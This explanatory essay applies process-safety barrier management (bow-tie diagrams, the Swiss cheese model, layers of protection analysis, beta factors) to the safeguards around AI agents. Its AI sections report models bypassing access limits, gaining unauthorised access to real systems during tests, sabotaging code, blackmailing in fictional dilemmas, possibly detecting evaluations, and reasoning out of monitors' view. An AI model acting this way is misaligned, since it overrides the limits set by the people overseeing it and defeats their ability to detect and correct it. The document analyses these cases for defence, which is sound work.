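# How safeguards against AI loss of control weaken: what barrier management in process safety teaches

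## Layers of protection in process plants and around AI systems

Process safety is the branch of engineering that deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases at chemical plants, refineries and oil platforms. Process engineers assume that any single protective measure will sometimes fail, so they place several in a row. Keeping each one in working order for the life of the plant is called barrier management. Companies that build advanced AI systems use a similar arrangement. They train a model to behave well, check its inputs and outputs, restrict what it can access, and prepare to switch it off. Process engineers have decades of experience with how such arrangements weaken, and some of it applies to AI.

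### A tank that can overflow

A fuel depot receives gasoline by pipeline or ship and stores it in steel tanks. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), a guide from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, covers tanks that have walls more than five metres high and fill at more than 100 cubic metres an hour. If the flow does not stop in time, the tank overflows.

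Several safeguards help prevent the tank from overflowing. The first is ordinary level control, in which a gauge measures the level and operators stop the transfer at a normal fill level some way below the rim. A high-level alarm is set above that level. When it sounds, an operator has to work out what has gone wrong and close a valve. The Health and Safety Executive insists that operators must not treat this alarm as their routine cue to stop filling, because filling should have ended before it sounds. A second sensor, set higher still and separate from the gauge, can trigger an automatic shut-off that closes valves or stops pumps. Each gap between these levels has to leave enough time for somebody to notice the rise, diagnose it and act, which at some depots includes walking from the control room to a hand-operated valve.

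If all of this fails and the tank overflows, a containment wall around the tank, called a bund, holds the liquid. Detectors may pick up the vapour, an alarm sounds across the site, people leave, and fire crews respond. Not all of these later measures protect against the same harm. A bund can keep gasoline out of the groundwater, but it does not prevent a vapour cloud, which can explode.

*Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018) uses the same accident, an overflowing gasoline tank, as a worked example. The handbook comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, and Britain's Energy Institute. The example illustrates four terms. A hazard is a material or activity with the potential to cause harm, here a large store of gasoline. A threat is anything that could start the chain of events leading to loss of control over the hazard. For example, the gauge may stick,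 someone may miscalculate the free space in the tank or send the delivery to the wrong tank, or the refinery supplying the depot may keep pumping after the depot has asked it to stop. The top event is the moment when control over the hazard is lost, here when gasoline comes over the rim. The consequences are what may follow, here an explosion, injuries or polluted water.

A demand is an occasion on which a protective measure has to work. Each time the level climbs past its normal limit, it places a demand on the alarm and the operator. If they succeed, there is no demand on the automatic shut-off. With a good alarm, the shut-off may therefore go for years without a real demand that would show whether it works.

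### The bow-tie diagram

Engineers draw all this as a bow-tie diagram. The top event is the knot in the middle, with the hazard written above it. Lines run from each threat on the left to the knot, and from the knot to each consequence on the right. Barriers are drawn across these lines. Those on the left are preventive barriers, and CCPS requires each one to be able, on its own, to stop a threat before it causes the top event. Those on the right are limiting barriers (the handbook's term is "mitigation barriers"), which need only reduce the harm.

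For the tank, the automatic shut-off and the operator's response to the alarm are on the left of the drawing, and the bund and evacuation are on the right. Level control normally keeps the tank from overfilling, but when the gauge sticks, level control itself starts the problem, so it cannot also count as a barrier against it. A more detailed drawing adds lines to each barrier to show what might weaken it and what keeps it effective.

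A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm. A barrier is a safeguard that can stop or limit a defined accident sequence by itself, and somebody must be able to check that it works. Training for the depot's operators is a safeguard but not a barrier, though it supports one, the operator who closes the valve.

Placing the knot is partly a matter of judgement. Energy Safety Canada's *A Barrier Focused Approach* (2020), a guide for oil and gas companies, offers the rule of thumb that the top event should have several possible causes and several possible consequences, and should come before major damage, while people can still recover the situation. In the guide's example, a drilling crew loses control of a well, and the knot can be either the loss of pressure at the bottom of the hole or the escape of gas at the surface. The blowout preventer, a device that seals the well at the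 surface, is a limiting barrier under the first choice and a preventive one under the second.

### Two senses of "loss of control"

Process engineers routinely use the term "loss of control", and they mean less by it than people who write about AI do. CCPS defines the top event as the moment when control or containment of the hazard is lost. Gasoline overflowing a tank is a loss of control in this sense, even if the staff still have the plant under control. They can shut the valve a minute later, and the bund may hold all the gasoline.

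AI loss of control is a graver condition than the event at the knot of a bowtie diagram. It means that an AI system acts outside the limits set by those responsible for it, and that they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Their inability to do so implies that some of the measures a process engineer would draw to the right of the knot, which are meant to limit the consequences of the event, have already failed or never existed.

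So AI loss of control is a poor choice of top event. By the Canadian rule of thumb, the top event should come earlier, when the system first acts outside its limits. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, logs in with a password it had no permission to use. If its operators notice and stop it within seconds, an engineer would record a top event, but nobody would call it AI loss of control. If they fail to notice, or the stop command does not work, the same episode can turn into AI loss of control, which belongs on the right of the diagram with the other consequences.

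In the rest of the drawing, the hazard is operating a capable model with access to tools. The threats include a malicious user request, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page, and a tendency the model learned in training to finish tasks by forbidden means.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

The layers follow the principle of defence in depth. Every protection can fail, so each needs others behind it that do not depend on it. The principle has a long history in nuclear engineering, where it took physical form as condensers to cool the reactor, automatic systems that start when pressure or temperature passes a threshold, and heavily confined spaces.

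The idea of layered protection reached a much wider public through the Swiss cheese model, whose history Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) trace in *Good and bad reasons*. In 1987, the psychologist James Reason was working on a book about human error when John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched overlapping planes on a napkin. Reason added the holes. Rob Lee proposed the comparison with Swiss cheese in the early 1990s, and the best-known version appeared in a medical journal in 2000.

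*Human error* (Reason, 2000) treats each protective layer as a slice of cheese. Some layers are engineered devices, and others are people or procedures. All have holes, and unlike the holes in real cheese, these are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". A hole in one slice seldom causes harm, because holes in many slices usually have to line up for a moment before a hazard can pass through them all.

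Reason distinguished two kinds of hole, active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an error or violation by someone at the front line, such as an operator who closes the wrong valve. A latent condition is a weakness already present in the system, often because of a decision about staffing, training or maintenance made far from the front line. Reason first called these "latent errors". Larouzee and Le Coze recount that he changed the term on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake.

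The holes may line up by coincidence, when unrelated faults in the slices happen to overlap, or because one cause has opened a hole in several slices at once, and the picture does not show which. An extra slice helps a great deal against coincidence but may help very little against a shared cause, since the new slice can have a hole in the same place.

Reason's earlier diagrams showed how management decisions on training, resources and maintenance affect the defences. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, compared successive versions and found that the 1997 version still showed what caused the weaknesses, while the 2000 version left this out. Perneger summarises the simplified model as one in which holes open and close at random and line up by chance. This natural reading of the picture optimistically assumes that the defences weaken independently of one another.

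Perneger also tested how well people understood the model by surveying specialists in health care quality and safety. The 85 who called themselves quite or very familiar with it agreed with him on about two thirds of 23 statements, where guessing would have given half. Nearly nine in ten saw that plugging a hole would make the system safer, but fewer than a third chose adding a slice. The sample was self-selected and the answer key was Perneger's own, so the scores are rough, but they suggest that two people who use the model may understand it differently.

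A more common complaint is that the Swiss cheese model is too linear. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes it as a chain-of-event model, along with a 1930s theory that pictured accidents as a row of falling dominoes. CCPS fairly replies that the slices do operate one after another, but the holes in them can develop in any way, and neither the Swiss cheese model nor the bow-tie assumes a particular mechanism. This answers the charge that the model is wrong, but it also means the model doesn't explain why holes line up. The handbook gives one possible reason, which is that too little money or late maintenance can affect many barriers at the same time.

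### The safeguards around an AI system

AI companies have adopted the term "defence in depth". In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) note that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse. They contrast it with an older ambition in the field to find one extremely dependable technique that would solve the alignment problem alone.

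Alignment training is the only safeguard in common use that acts inside the model. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model tends to act as its developers intend. Usually, people judge samples of the model's output, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is then trained to produce output that the second scores highly. In another version, an AI system that follows a written set of principles makes many of the judgements. Refusal training is the part of alignment training that makes a model decline harmful requests or actions. Its results are stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, so engineers have no separate device to remove and test.

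The other safeguards act from outside the model. Classifiers are programs, often smaller AI models, that label text as permitted or forbidden. An input classifier checks a request before the main model answers it, and an output classifier checks the answer and can block it before it reaches the user.

A monitor, often another AI model, reads what an agent writes and does over the course of a task, sometimes including its written reasoning, and raises an alert if something looks wrong. Like the alarm on the tank, the alert has no effect until a person or a program acts on it. As with the blowout preventer, a monitor's place in the bow-tie depends on timing. A monitor that holds up an action until it has been checked is on the left of the knot, and one that reads the logs an hour later is on the right.

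Access controls are technical limits on what a model can reach. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an agent can run programs without accessing anything outside it. Network restrictions limit which websites the agent can reach, and permissions limit which files and accounts it can use. When configured correctly, these controls make certain actions impossible, so they don't depend on detecting whether an action is harmful.

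Human approval requires an agent to wait for a person's agreement before it carries out certain actions, such as making a payment or deleting a database. This safeguard's value depends on whether that person has the time and knowledge to say no.

Shutdown and incident response both belong to the right of the knot in the bow-tie diagram. In a shutdown, the operators or an automatic trigger stop the running system and cut off its access to tools and accounts. This works only if someone knows where the system is running and can still stop it there. In incident response, people then establish what the system did, replace stolen passwords, repair the damage, warn those affected, and close the gap in the safeguards before anyone restarts the system.

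For both the tank and the AI system, the number of layers is a poor guide to how much protection they give. If the depot's high-level alarm uses the same gauge that the operators use to control filling, a stuck gauge can hide an overfill from the operators and keep the alarm from sounding. A monitor built from the same model as the agent it checks could have the same blind spots. Layers can also weaken after they are installed. *Use of Live Barrier Models to Manage Risk* (Joseph, 2021), written by a process safety engineer at a natural gas company, lists worn equipment, temporary bypasses, changes in operation and missed maintenance among the causes of new holes in the layers.

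Process engineers have long studied how well layers of protection work when they share causes of failure and decay in use. The hazards they deal with, such as gasoline in a storage tank, have no aims of their own. Some of their answers may not apply to a capable AI system, because it might look for weaknesses in its safeguards.

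## Which AI safeguards count as barriers

Norway's oil and gas safety regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), complained in *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017) that many people use the word "barrier" too broadly, for anything that might help to prevent an incident or limit the damage. They then struggle to write requirements that anyone could check.

PSA starts instead from the barrier function, which is the task or role of a barrier, such as reducing the pressure in a leaking section of pipe. Barrier elements are the equipment, people and actions that together perform this function. The technical elements are equipment and systems, here the push buttons, the fire and gas logic and the valves. The organisational elements are people with a defined role and the competence for it, such as the control room operator. The operational elements are the actions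 those people must perform, here starting the pressure relief by hand. A company has described its barrier if it can answer "Who does what with which equipment".

Each element also needs a performance requirement, which is a verifiable requirement for its properties. PSA groups these properties under functionality (the effect on the course of events), integrity (being in place and intact at all times) and robustness (coping with conditions somewhat different from those the designers expected, and surviving the accident itself). For evacuating a platform, the requirements might cover how audible the alarm is, how often the crew take part in drills, and how soon somebody must give the warning. Requirements need not all be numerical. For example, attending a course may prove little, so somebody has to assess what the person can now do.

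### Effective, independent and auditable

The CCPS and Energy Institute handbook on bow-ties is stricter and requires a barrier to be effective, independent and auditable. When needed, an effective preventive barrier stops the threat on its own, and an effective limiting barrier makes the consequences substantially less severe. A barrier is independent if neither the threat nor the failure of another barrier on the same line would disable it. Full independence is rare, and engineers can calculate the effect of a shared weakness. A barrier is auditable if tests or inspection can establish that it will work when needed.

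Many useful measures fail this test because, like the training of the depot's operators, they only support a barrier. An inspection may find a corroded valve, but it does not stop gasoline from rising in a tank. The handbook calls such measures degradation controls. PSA likewise accepts that a written procedure can be a useful aid but does not count it as a barrier element. It also does not count a safe job analysis, in which a crew reviews the risks of a task before starting. If the analysis leads the crew to set up a temporary barrier, PSA counts that barrier but not the analysis.

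### A bow-tie for a software agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to fix bugs in its software. The agent reads bug reports, edits a copy of the code, runs commands in a sandbox and submits its changes as pull requests, which an employee must approve before the code goes live. The company could draw the following bow-tie.

| Part of the diagram | Contents |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A capable agent with a command line and access to the company's code |
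| Threats | An attacker's instruction hidden in a bug report; an employee's request that goes beyond that employee's authority; a learned tendency to finish tasks by forbidden means |
| Preventive safeguards | Refusal training; classifiers on inputs and actions; sandbox, network limits and permissions; a monitor that can hold an action; human approval of pull requests |
| Top event | The agent completes its first action outside its limits |
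| Limiting safeguards | A monitor that reads logs afterwards; shutdown; cancelling the agent's passwords; restoring backups |
| Consequences | An outage; stolen data; damage to another company's systems; AI loss of control |

If the agent tries to open a forbidden connection and the network limit blocks it, the attempt is a demand on that limit, and the top event has not happened. A badly configured sandbox is a failed barrier. It starts nothing by itself, so it is not listed among the threats.

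The threat from the agent's own tendencies has precedents. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and had also worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of agents built on leading models, including some that sabotaged code.

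Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, such as sandboxes, classifiers and pull request reviews.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers the bow-tie method for AI loss of control and decides against it on methodological grounds. It also finds numerical modelling unworkable, partly because no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened and no established framework breaks one down into measurable steps. The bow-tie diagram above is meant only to sort the safeguards so that each can be examined. It contains no probabilities, and its top event is a kind of action that companies have already seen.

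### Refusal training as a property of the hazard

Norwegian regulations distinguish between barriers and what PSA calls safe and robust solutions. A company should first design its plant so that dangerous situations rarely arise, and then add barriers because some will arise anyway. Replacing a toxic solvent with a milder one is a safe and robust solution rather than a barrier, because it makes every leak less harmful but doesn't detect or stop any.

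Refusal training, and alignment training generally, looks like a change of solvent, since it alters the thing that the company is operating. There is also a case for calling it a barrier. If a bug report contains a hidden instruction to send out passwords and the agent declines, the agent has recognised a threat and stopped it, much as an automatic shut-off would. But this barrier is not fully independent of the threat, because the weights that are supposed to reject the attacker's text also process it. For the third threat in the table, a learned tendency to use forbidden means, there is no independence at all, because the tendency is itself a failure of the training. Level control at the fuel depot has the same problem when its gauge sticks.

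The effectiveness of the training depends heavily on how developers do it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could protect itself or reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage of research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the sample answers also gave ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

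The most efficient training material was a set of conversations, very unlike the test, in which a human user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. Kutasov and colleagues obtained the same improvement from 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations as from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on a broader automated audit. In another experiment, training a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In related runs, the benefits of this approach persisted through later training.

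So some alignment training carries over to situations unlike those in the training material. Seven months later, however, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly. Writing on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey reported that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues had found that the most direct method worked mainly on the test it imitated, and their better methods succeeded on a limited set of tests.

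Auditing is harder still. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. An alarm adjusted to respond only to its test button would have the same defect. Kutasov and colleagues add that a later model's score of zero on these dilemmas does not guarantee the same result in other situations. Developers cannot simply inspect the training recipe instead. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training in the last stage could still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on in an earlier stage.

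Refusal training therefore belongs in the hazard box, as a property of the agent that should make demands on the barriers less frequent. Comparing it to a milder solvent slightly overstates its reliability, because a solvent's toxicity doesn't depend on the label on the drum. In tests by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

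### Monitors: detect, decide, act

In the CCPS handbook, an active barrier (one that has to respond to something) needs something to detect the problem, someone or something to decide what to do, and someone or something to act. If any of these is missing, there is no barrier. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly describes AI monitoring as able to prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering automated safeguards or human review.

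The whole chain also has to finish in time:

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm)

Here *t*(harm) is the time from the first detectable sign to the harm the barrier should prevent. Suppose a monitor flags a suspicious command after 5 seconds, the engineer on call takes 10 minutes to open and understand the alert, and suspending the agent takes another minute. This response, which takes just over 11 minutes, may stop an agent that needs an hour to copy an archive, but it comes too late to stop a command that deletes a database in 20 seconds. At the fuel depot, engineers can calculate the available time from the pumping rate and the free space in the tank. A software agent has no comparable fixed rate, so the company has to plan for the fastest harmful action the agent's permissions allow.

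One solution is to let a program decide and act. A blocking classifier does this, and it also does the detection. Another is to hold the AI's action until a check is complete. This delays the company's work, but the harm cannot begin before the decision, however slow the reviewer is.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an extreme case of late detection. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the first pass, and found nothing else as severe. Such a search helps a company notify victims and correct its methods, but it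 could not have prevented an intrusion seven months earlier.

Even a fast chain depends on the quality of detection. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced AI agent review the actions and written reasoning of another. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make this review possible are weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated. One reason, according to Lindsey, is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Anthropic also runs monitors that draw on a model's internal activity, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable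 enough yet to be a primary line of defence.

A monitor is easier to audit than refusal training. Engineers can feed it recordings of known misbehaviour and count how many it catches, although the result applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour they included. The monitor's independence is doubtful if it runs on the same model as the agent. For the software agent, a monitor that can hold or stop an action counts as a barrier if its measured performance is good enough. A monitor that only writes alerts to a log that nobody reads until morning provides detection, which is just the first part of the chain.

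### Human approval

Requiring approval of pull requests solves the timing problem, because a change can't go live until it has been approved. In the Norwegian terms, the reviewer is the organisational element, reading the change and accepting or rejecting it is the operational element, and the software that blocks unapproved code from going live is the technical element. If an administrator's account lets the agent approve its own changes, the technical element is missing, and even a diligent reviewer can't stop those changes.

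Detection is the weak part, because sabotaged code can look like an ordinary mistake, and a reviewer who has to read many changes quickly may miss both. According to PSA, people are flexible and can see new patterns, but they also misunderstand complex situations and act slowly. The review is also less independent when the reviewer relies on the agent's own summary of what it changed.

The company can audit human approval by inserting changes with known flaws and counting how many the reviewers reject. It should do this while the reviewers have their normal workload. Without this figure, the company doesn't know whether this safeguard is a barrier.

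### Access controls

Access controls come closest to passing all three criteria. PSA normally prefers passive barriers, such as a fire-resistant wall, to active ones, because passive barriers work without being triggered. A sandbox with no internet connection works similarly, whatever the agent's reason for attempting an action. An engineer can audit the sandbox by trying to reach an outside website from inside it.

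A control can exist only on paper. In all four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, Claude was working in test environments built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the environments to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, the models were also running without the safeguards against hacking that come with released versions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed these incidents, and another in AISI's own testing, partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Without isolation from the internet, the outcome depended on the models' dispositions, which were inadequate.

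A control may also be in place but possible to bypass. In October, Anthropic described unintended actions by Claude that included using link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Access controls also cannot block actions that the job requires. The software agent has to be able to change code, and a sandbox does not distinguish a repair from sabotage. Access controls can therefore be a full barrier against theft of the customer database, if the agent has no route to it, without being a barrier against a harmful pull request.

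### Evaluations and safety frameworks

Before releasing a model, developers test what it can do and how it behaves. These tests provide information, but they end before the agent starts work, so they cannot interrupt anything it does. In a plant they would count as inspection rather than as a barrier. Withholding a model that fails the tests can protect people better than any barrier, but it does so by not introducing the hazard in the first place.

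The information is also incomplete. One limitation Anthropic lists in its August risk assessment is that models may detect evaluations more often than the company believes. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the company's auditing methods cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

A published safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangers it will assess and what protections it will require. It cannot be a barrier element under the Norwegian reasoning about procedures, but it can oblige the developer to build barriers and can help outsiders audit them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, commits the company to publishing risk reports every three to six months.

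How much an outsider can audit depends on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future. Aמreview on these terms is like a refinery inspection that assesses the operator's argument for why the valves should work without testing any of them.

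### Shutdown and incident response

To the right of the knot, shutdown is the last part of the detect-decide-act chain, so a monitor or a person has to trigger it. It is effective only if the operators can stop every running copy of the agent and cancel its passwords. It is independent only if the stop command does not pass through software that the agent can edit, a condition that deserves attention when the agent's job is to edit software. The company can easily audit shutdown by stopping the agent on an ordinary working day and timing how long it takes.

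"Incident response" is too broad to put through the test. Having a named, practised team restore a damaged database from a backup within an hour can be a limiting barrier against an outage. It has no effect on data that has already left the company, just as the bund around a fuel tank does not contain vapour.

### Whether the criteria exclude too much

Engineers developed these criteria with valves, sensors and walls in mind, and a critic could say that the criteria exclude much of what keeps an AI system safe. Refusal training, evaluations and safety frameworks don't count as barriers, and human approval and monitoring count only under certain conditions.

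The usual reply is that the petroleum industry applies the same kind of test to people. *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (Hauge and Øien, 2016), written for the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, emphasises organisational and operational elements because the industry had concentrated on technical ones. It sets out the same steps for all three types: define the element, state its performance requirements, identify what influences it, and plan how and how often to verify it. A code reviewer could pass such a test, as a control room operator can.

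The reply is right about the method but overstates how well companies apply it. Norway has had a general requirement for barriers since 2002, yet in 2017 the PSA reported that its audits had found companies identifying the human contribution only to a limited extent. AI developers who want to assess their reviewers and incident teams in this way can borrow the procedure but should not assume that the oil industry has perfected it.

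An AI safeguard can count as a barrier even if it sometimes fails. Process engineers expect every barrier to fail sometimes and try to estimate how often. This is difficult for refusal training because its failure rate can change greatly with the situation, so a rate measured in one set of tests may not hold in the next.

Refusal training is still important even though it is not on the list of barriers. PSA gives priority to measures that make accidents less likely over those that limit the consequences, and it treats barriers as a supplement to a safe design. A company might reasonably spend more on training its model than on any barrier around it. But it would be a mistake to count the training twice, as the reason the agent seldom misbehaves and also as a barrier that stops it when it does.

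Even if the list of barriers is correct, checking them one at a time will not show whether they can fail together. Hauge and Øien caution that attention to single barriers may not prevent major accidents, because several barriers fail at once in those accidents.

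## Common-cause failure and the limits of adding layers

Suppose the fuel depot's high-level alarm, counting the operator who has to respond to it, fails on 1 demand in 10, and the automatic shut-off behind it also fails on 1 demand in 10. Each figure is a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a barrier fails when it is needed. Multiplying the two gives the correct chance that both fail, 1 in 100, only if they fail independently.

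Two failures, A and B, are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other:

P(B | A) = P(B), and so P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Here P(B | A) means the probability of B given that A has happened. Let A be a failure of the alarm and B a failure of the shut-off, and suppose each happens on 1 demand in 10. If the shut-off is no more likely to fail when the alarm has failed, both fail on 1 demand in 100. But if lightning tends to knock out both, the shut-off might fail half the time when the alarm has failed. Both would then fail on 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of demands, five times as often. An engineer who tested each barrier separately would measure a failure rate of 1 in 10 for both barriers in either case, and could not tell whether they were independent.

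### Coincidence, common cause and cascade

Independent barriers sometimes fail together by coincidence, as when a cable to the alarm breaks in the same week that a valve seizes. Multiplying the barriers' individual failure probabilities gives the right rate for such coincidences.

In a common-cause failure, two or more barriers fail from the same cause, as when a technician uses the same wrong figure to set both of the tank's level sensors. In a cascading failure, one failure causes the next. If one of two fire pumps stops, for example, the other may burn out from carrying the whole load. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) leave cascades out of their count in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, a field study for SINTEF. They say that cascades matter but spread between different types of equipment, do not fit the usual models, and are hard to recognise in maintenance records.

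A common-cause failure needs a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic reason a component fails, such as sand in a pipe. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to that cause, as when two similar valves are in the same stretch of pipe. Components that share a technician, procedure, supplier or design are also coupled, as an AI agent and its monitor would be if they were built on the same model.

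Sorting real events into these categories can take some investigation. On one Norwegian installation, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. Investigators found that all of them drew hydraulic power from one unit, which a maintenance crew had just overhauled, probably leaving air in the lines. The event had looked like a common-cause failure of the valves, but Hauge and colleagues would treat such a unit as a separate component whose failure causes the valves to fail.

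### Layers of protection analysis

Process engineers often use layers of protection analysis to decide whether a plant has enough barriers. They take one cause and one consequence at a time, as AIChE's *LOPA*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, explains. They estimate how often the initiating event occurs, and multiply this frequency by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each layer:

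frequency of overflow = frequency of initiating event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

If the depot's gauge sticks once in ten years, and the alarm and the shut-off each have a PFD of 0.1, the tank overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. To estimate how often an explosion kills someone, engineers also multiply by the chance that the vapour ignites and the chance that somebody is close enough to die.

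The multiplication is valid only for independent layers, so the method has strict rules about which layers count. The Health and Safety Executive and the CCPS handbook require every layer to pass the same three tests. In the simplest version of the method, a layer gets no separate credit if it shares a sensor, an operator or a valve with another layer or with the initiating event. If the depot's alarm takes its reading from the stuck gauge, the alarm's PFD in the calculation above is 1 instead of 0.1, and the calculated overflow frequency is once in a hundred years.

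The regulator also accepts a more detailed version, in which analysts have to show "sufficient" independence. After a gauge failure, they may count an operator's response to a separate alarm, even if the same operator was controlling the filling. But if the accident began when that operator forgot to stop the transfer, analysts may have to assume that the operator will miss the alarm too. They also may not claim that an alarm reduces the risk by more than a factor of ten if it runs through the plant's ordinary control system, however good its record.

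Companies have found these rules hard to follow. In 2005, a tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England and the vapour exploded. Companies running similar depots in Britain later sent the regulator their analyses of the risk of overfilling a tank. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) looked at 15 of them, seven in detail. Many failed to show that the layers were independent, often because the same level instrument or controller appeared in more than one layer. In 11 of the 15, both existing layers were alarms that needed an operator to respond.

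One company listed a failure of its automatic tank gauge as an initiating event, then took credit for the alarm that the same gauge produces. It gave its three layers PFDs of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.42, which multiply to about 0.05. When the gauge fails, the alarm fails too, and the PFDs of the other two layers multiply to about 0.17. Chambers and colleagues found similar double counting in parts of the analyses that didn't concern barriers. Some analyses used low staffing to argue that nobody was likely to be near the tank, then used it again to lower the chance of a death. The reviewers had only the companies' paperwork, so some of the layers may have been more independent than the analyses showed.

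Giving no credit to a layer that shares a part with another is safe but crude, because such a layer will still stop some accidents. The abstract of *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* calls this approach pessimistic and the assumption of full independence possibly too optimistic. Engineers need a way to calculate how much partial credit to give.

### The beta factor

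The most popular tool for this is the beta factor, written β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners. Suppose a plant has *n* similar barriers, each with a probability *q* of failing on demand. The model splits *q* into a shared part and a separate part:

*q* = β*q* + (1 − β)*q*

All the barriers fail if the shared cause strikes, which has probability β*q*, or if each fails for its own separate reason, which has probability (1 − β)*q* multiplied by itself *n* times. Ignoring a very small overlap, the total is:

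P(all *n* fail) ≈ β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]ⁿ

Three independent barriers that each fail on 1 demand in 10 will all fail together on 0.1³ = 0.001 of demands. If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three (β = 0.1), that cause alone defeats them on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of demands. Separate failures that happen to coincide add 0.09³, or about 0.0007, so the total is about 0.0107, more than ten times the figure for independent barriers.

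| Number of barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| Any larger number | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0.01 |

The second barrier is still well worth having. The fourth adds almost nothing, because the separate failures it guards against were already rare and the shared cause disables it along with the others. The company would do better to keep three barriers and halve β to 0.05. That lowers the total to about 0.0059, which is less than any number of barriers can reach at the old β. A fourth barrier that the shared cause could not disable would be better still. If it also fails 1 time in 10, it cuts the total from 0.0107 to about 0.0011.

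The model simplifies by assuming that a shared cause disables either every component in a group or none. In practice, a shared cause sometimes disables only two or three components in a group of four. Hauge and colleagues use an extended version of the model that adds correction factors for such cases.

The beta factor is an even rougher approximation for layers of different kinds, because its inventors designed it for sets of identical components. Suppose two barriers each fail 1 time in 10 and a third, of a different design, fails 1 time in 1,000. Applying a β of 0.1 to the weaker barriers gives a shared failure probability of 0.01, or 1 time in 100. All three cannot fail together that often, because the third fails only a tenth as often in total. A shared cause still sets a minimum risk for unlike layers, but a table of beta factors cannot supply its value.

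### Shared failures at six petroleum facilities

Until 2015, the petroleum industry's beta factors came mostly from expert judgement and from nuclear plants. To measure them, SINTEF researchers reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six onshore and offshore facilities, covering three to four years at each. They did this in meetings of three to five days with the facilities' own specialists, who could often supply details missing from terse entries. The researchers looked for dormant failures, which stay hidden until a test or a demand reveals them, and counted failures as shared if similar components had failed from the same root cause at about the same time, typically in the same round of tests.

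| Equipment | Dormant failures | Of which shared | β used before | β suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves (which release pressure) | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
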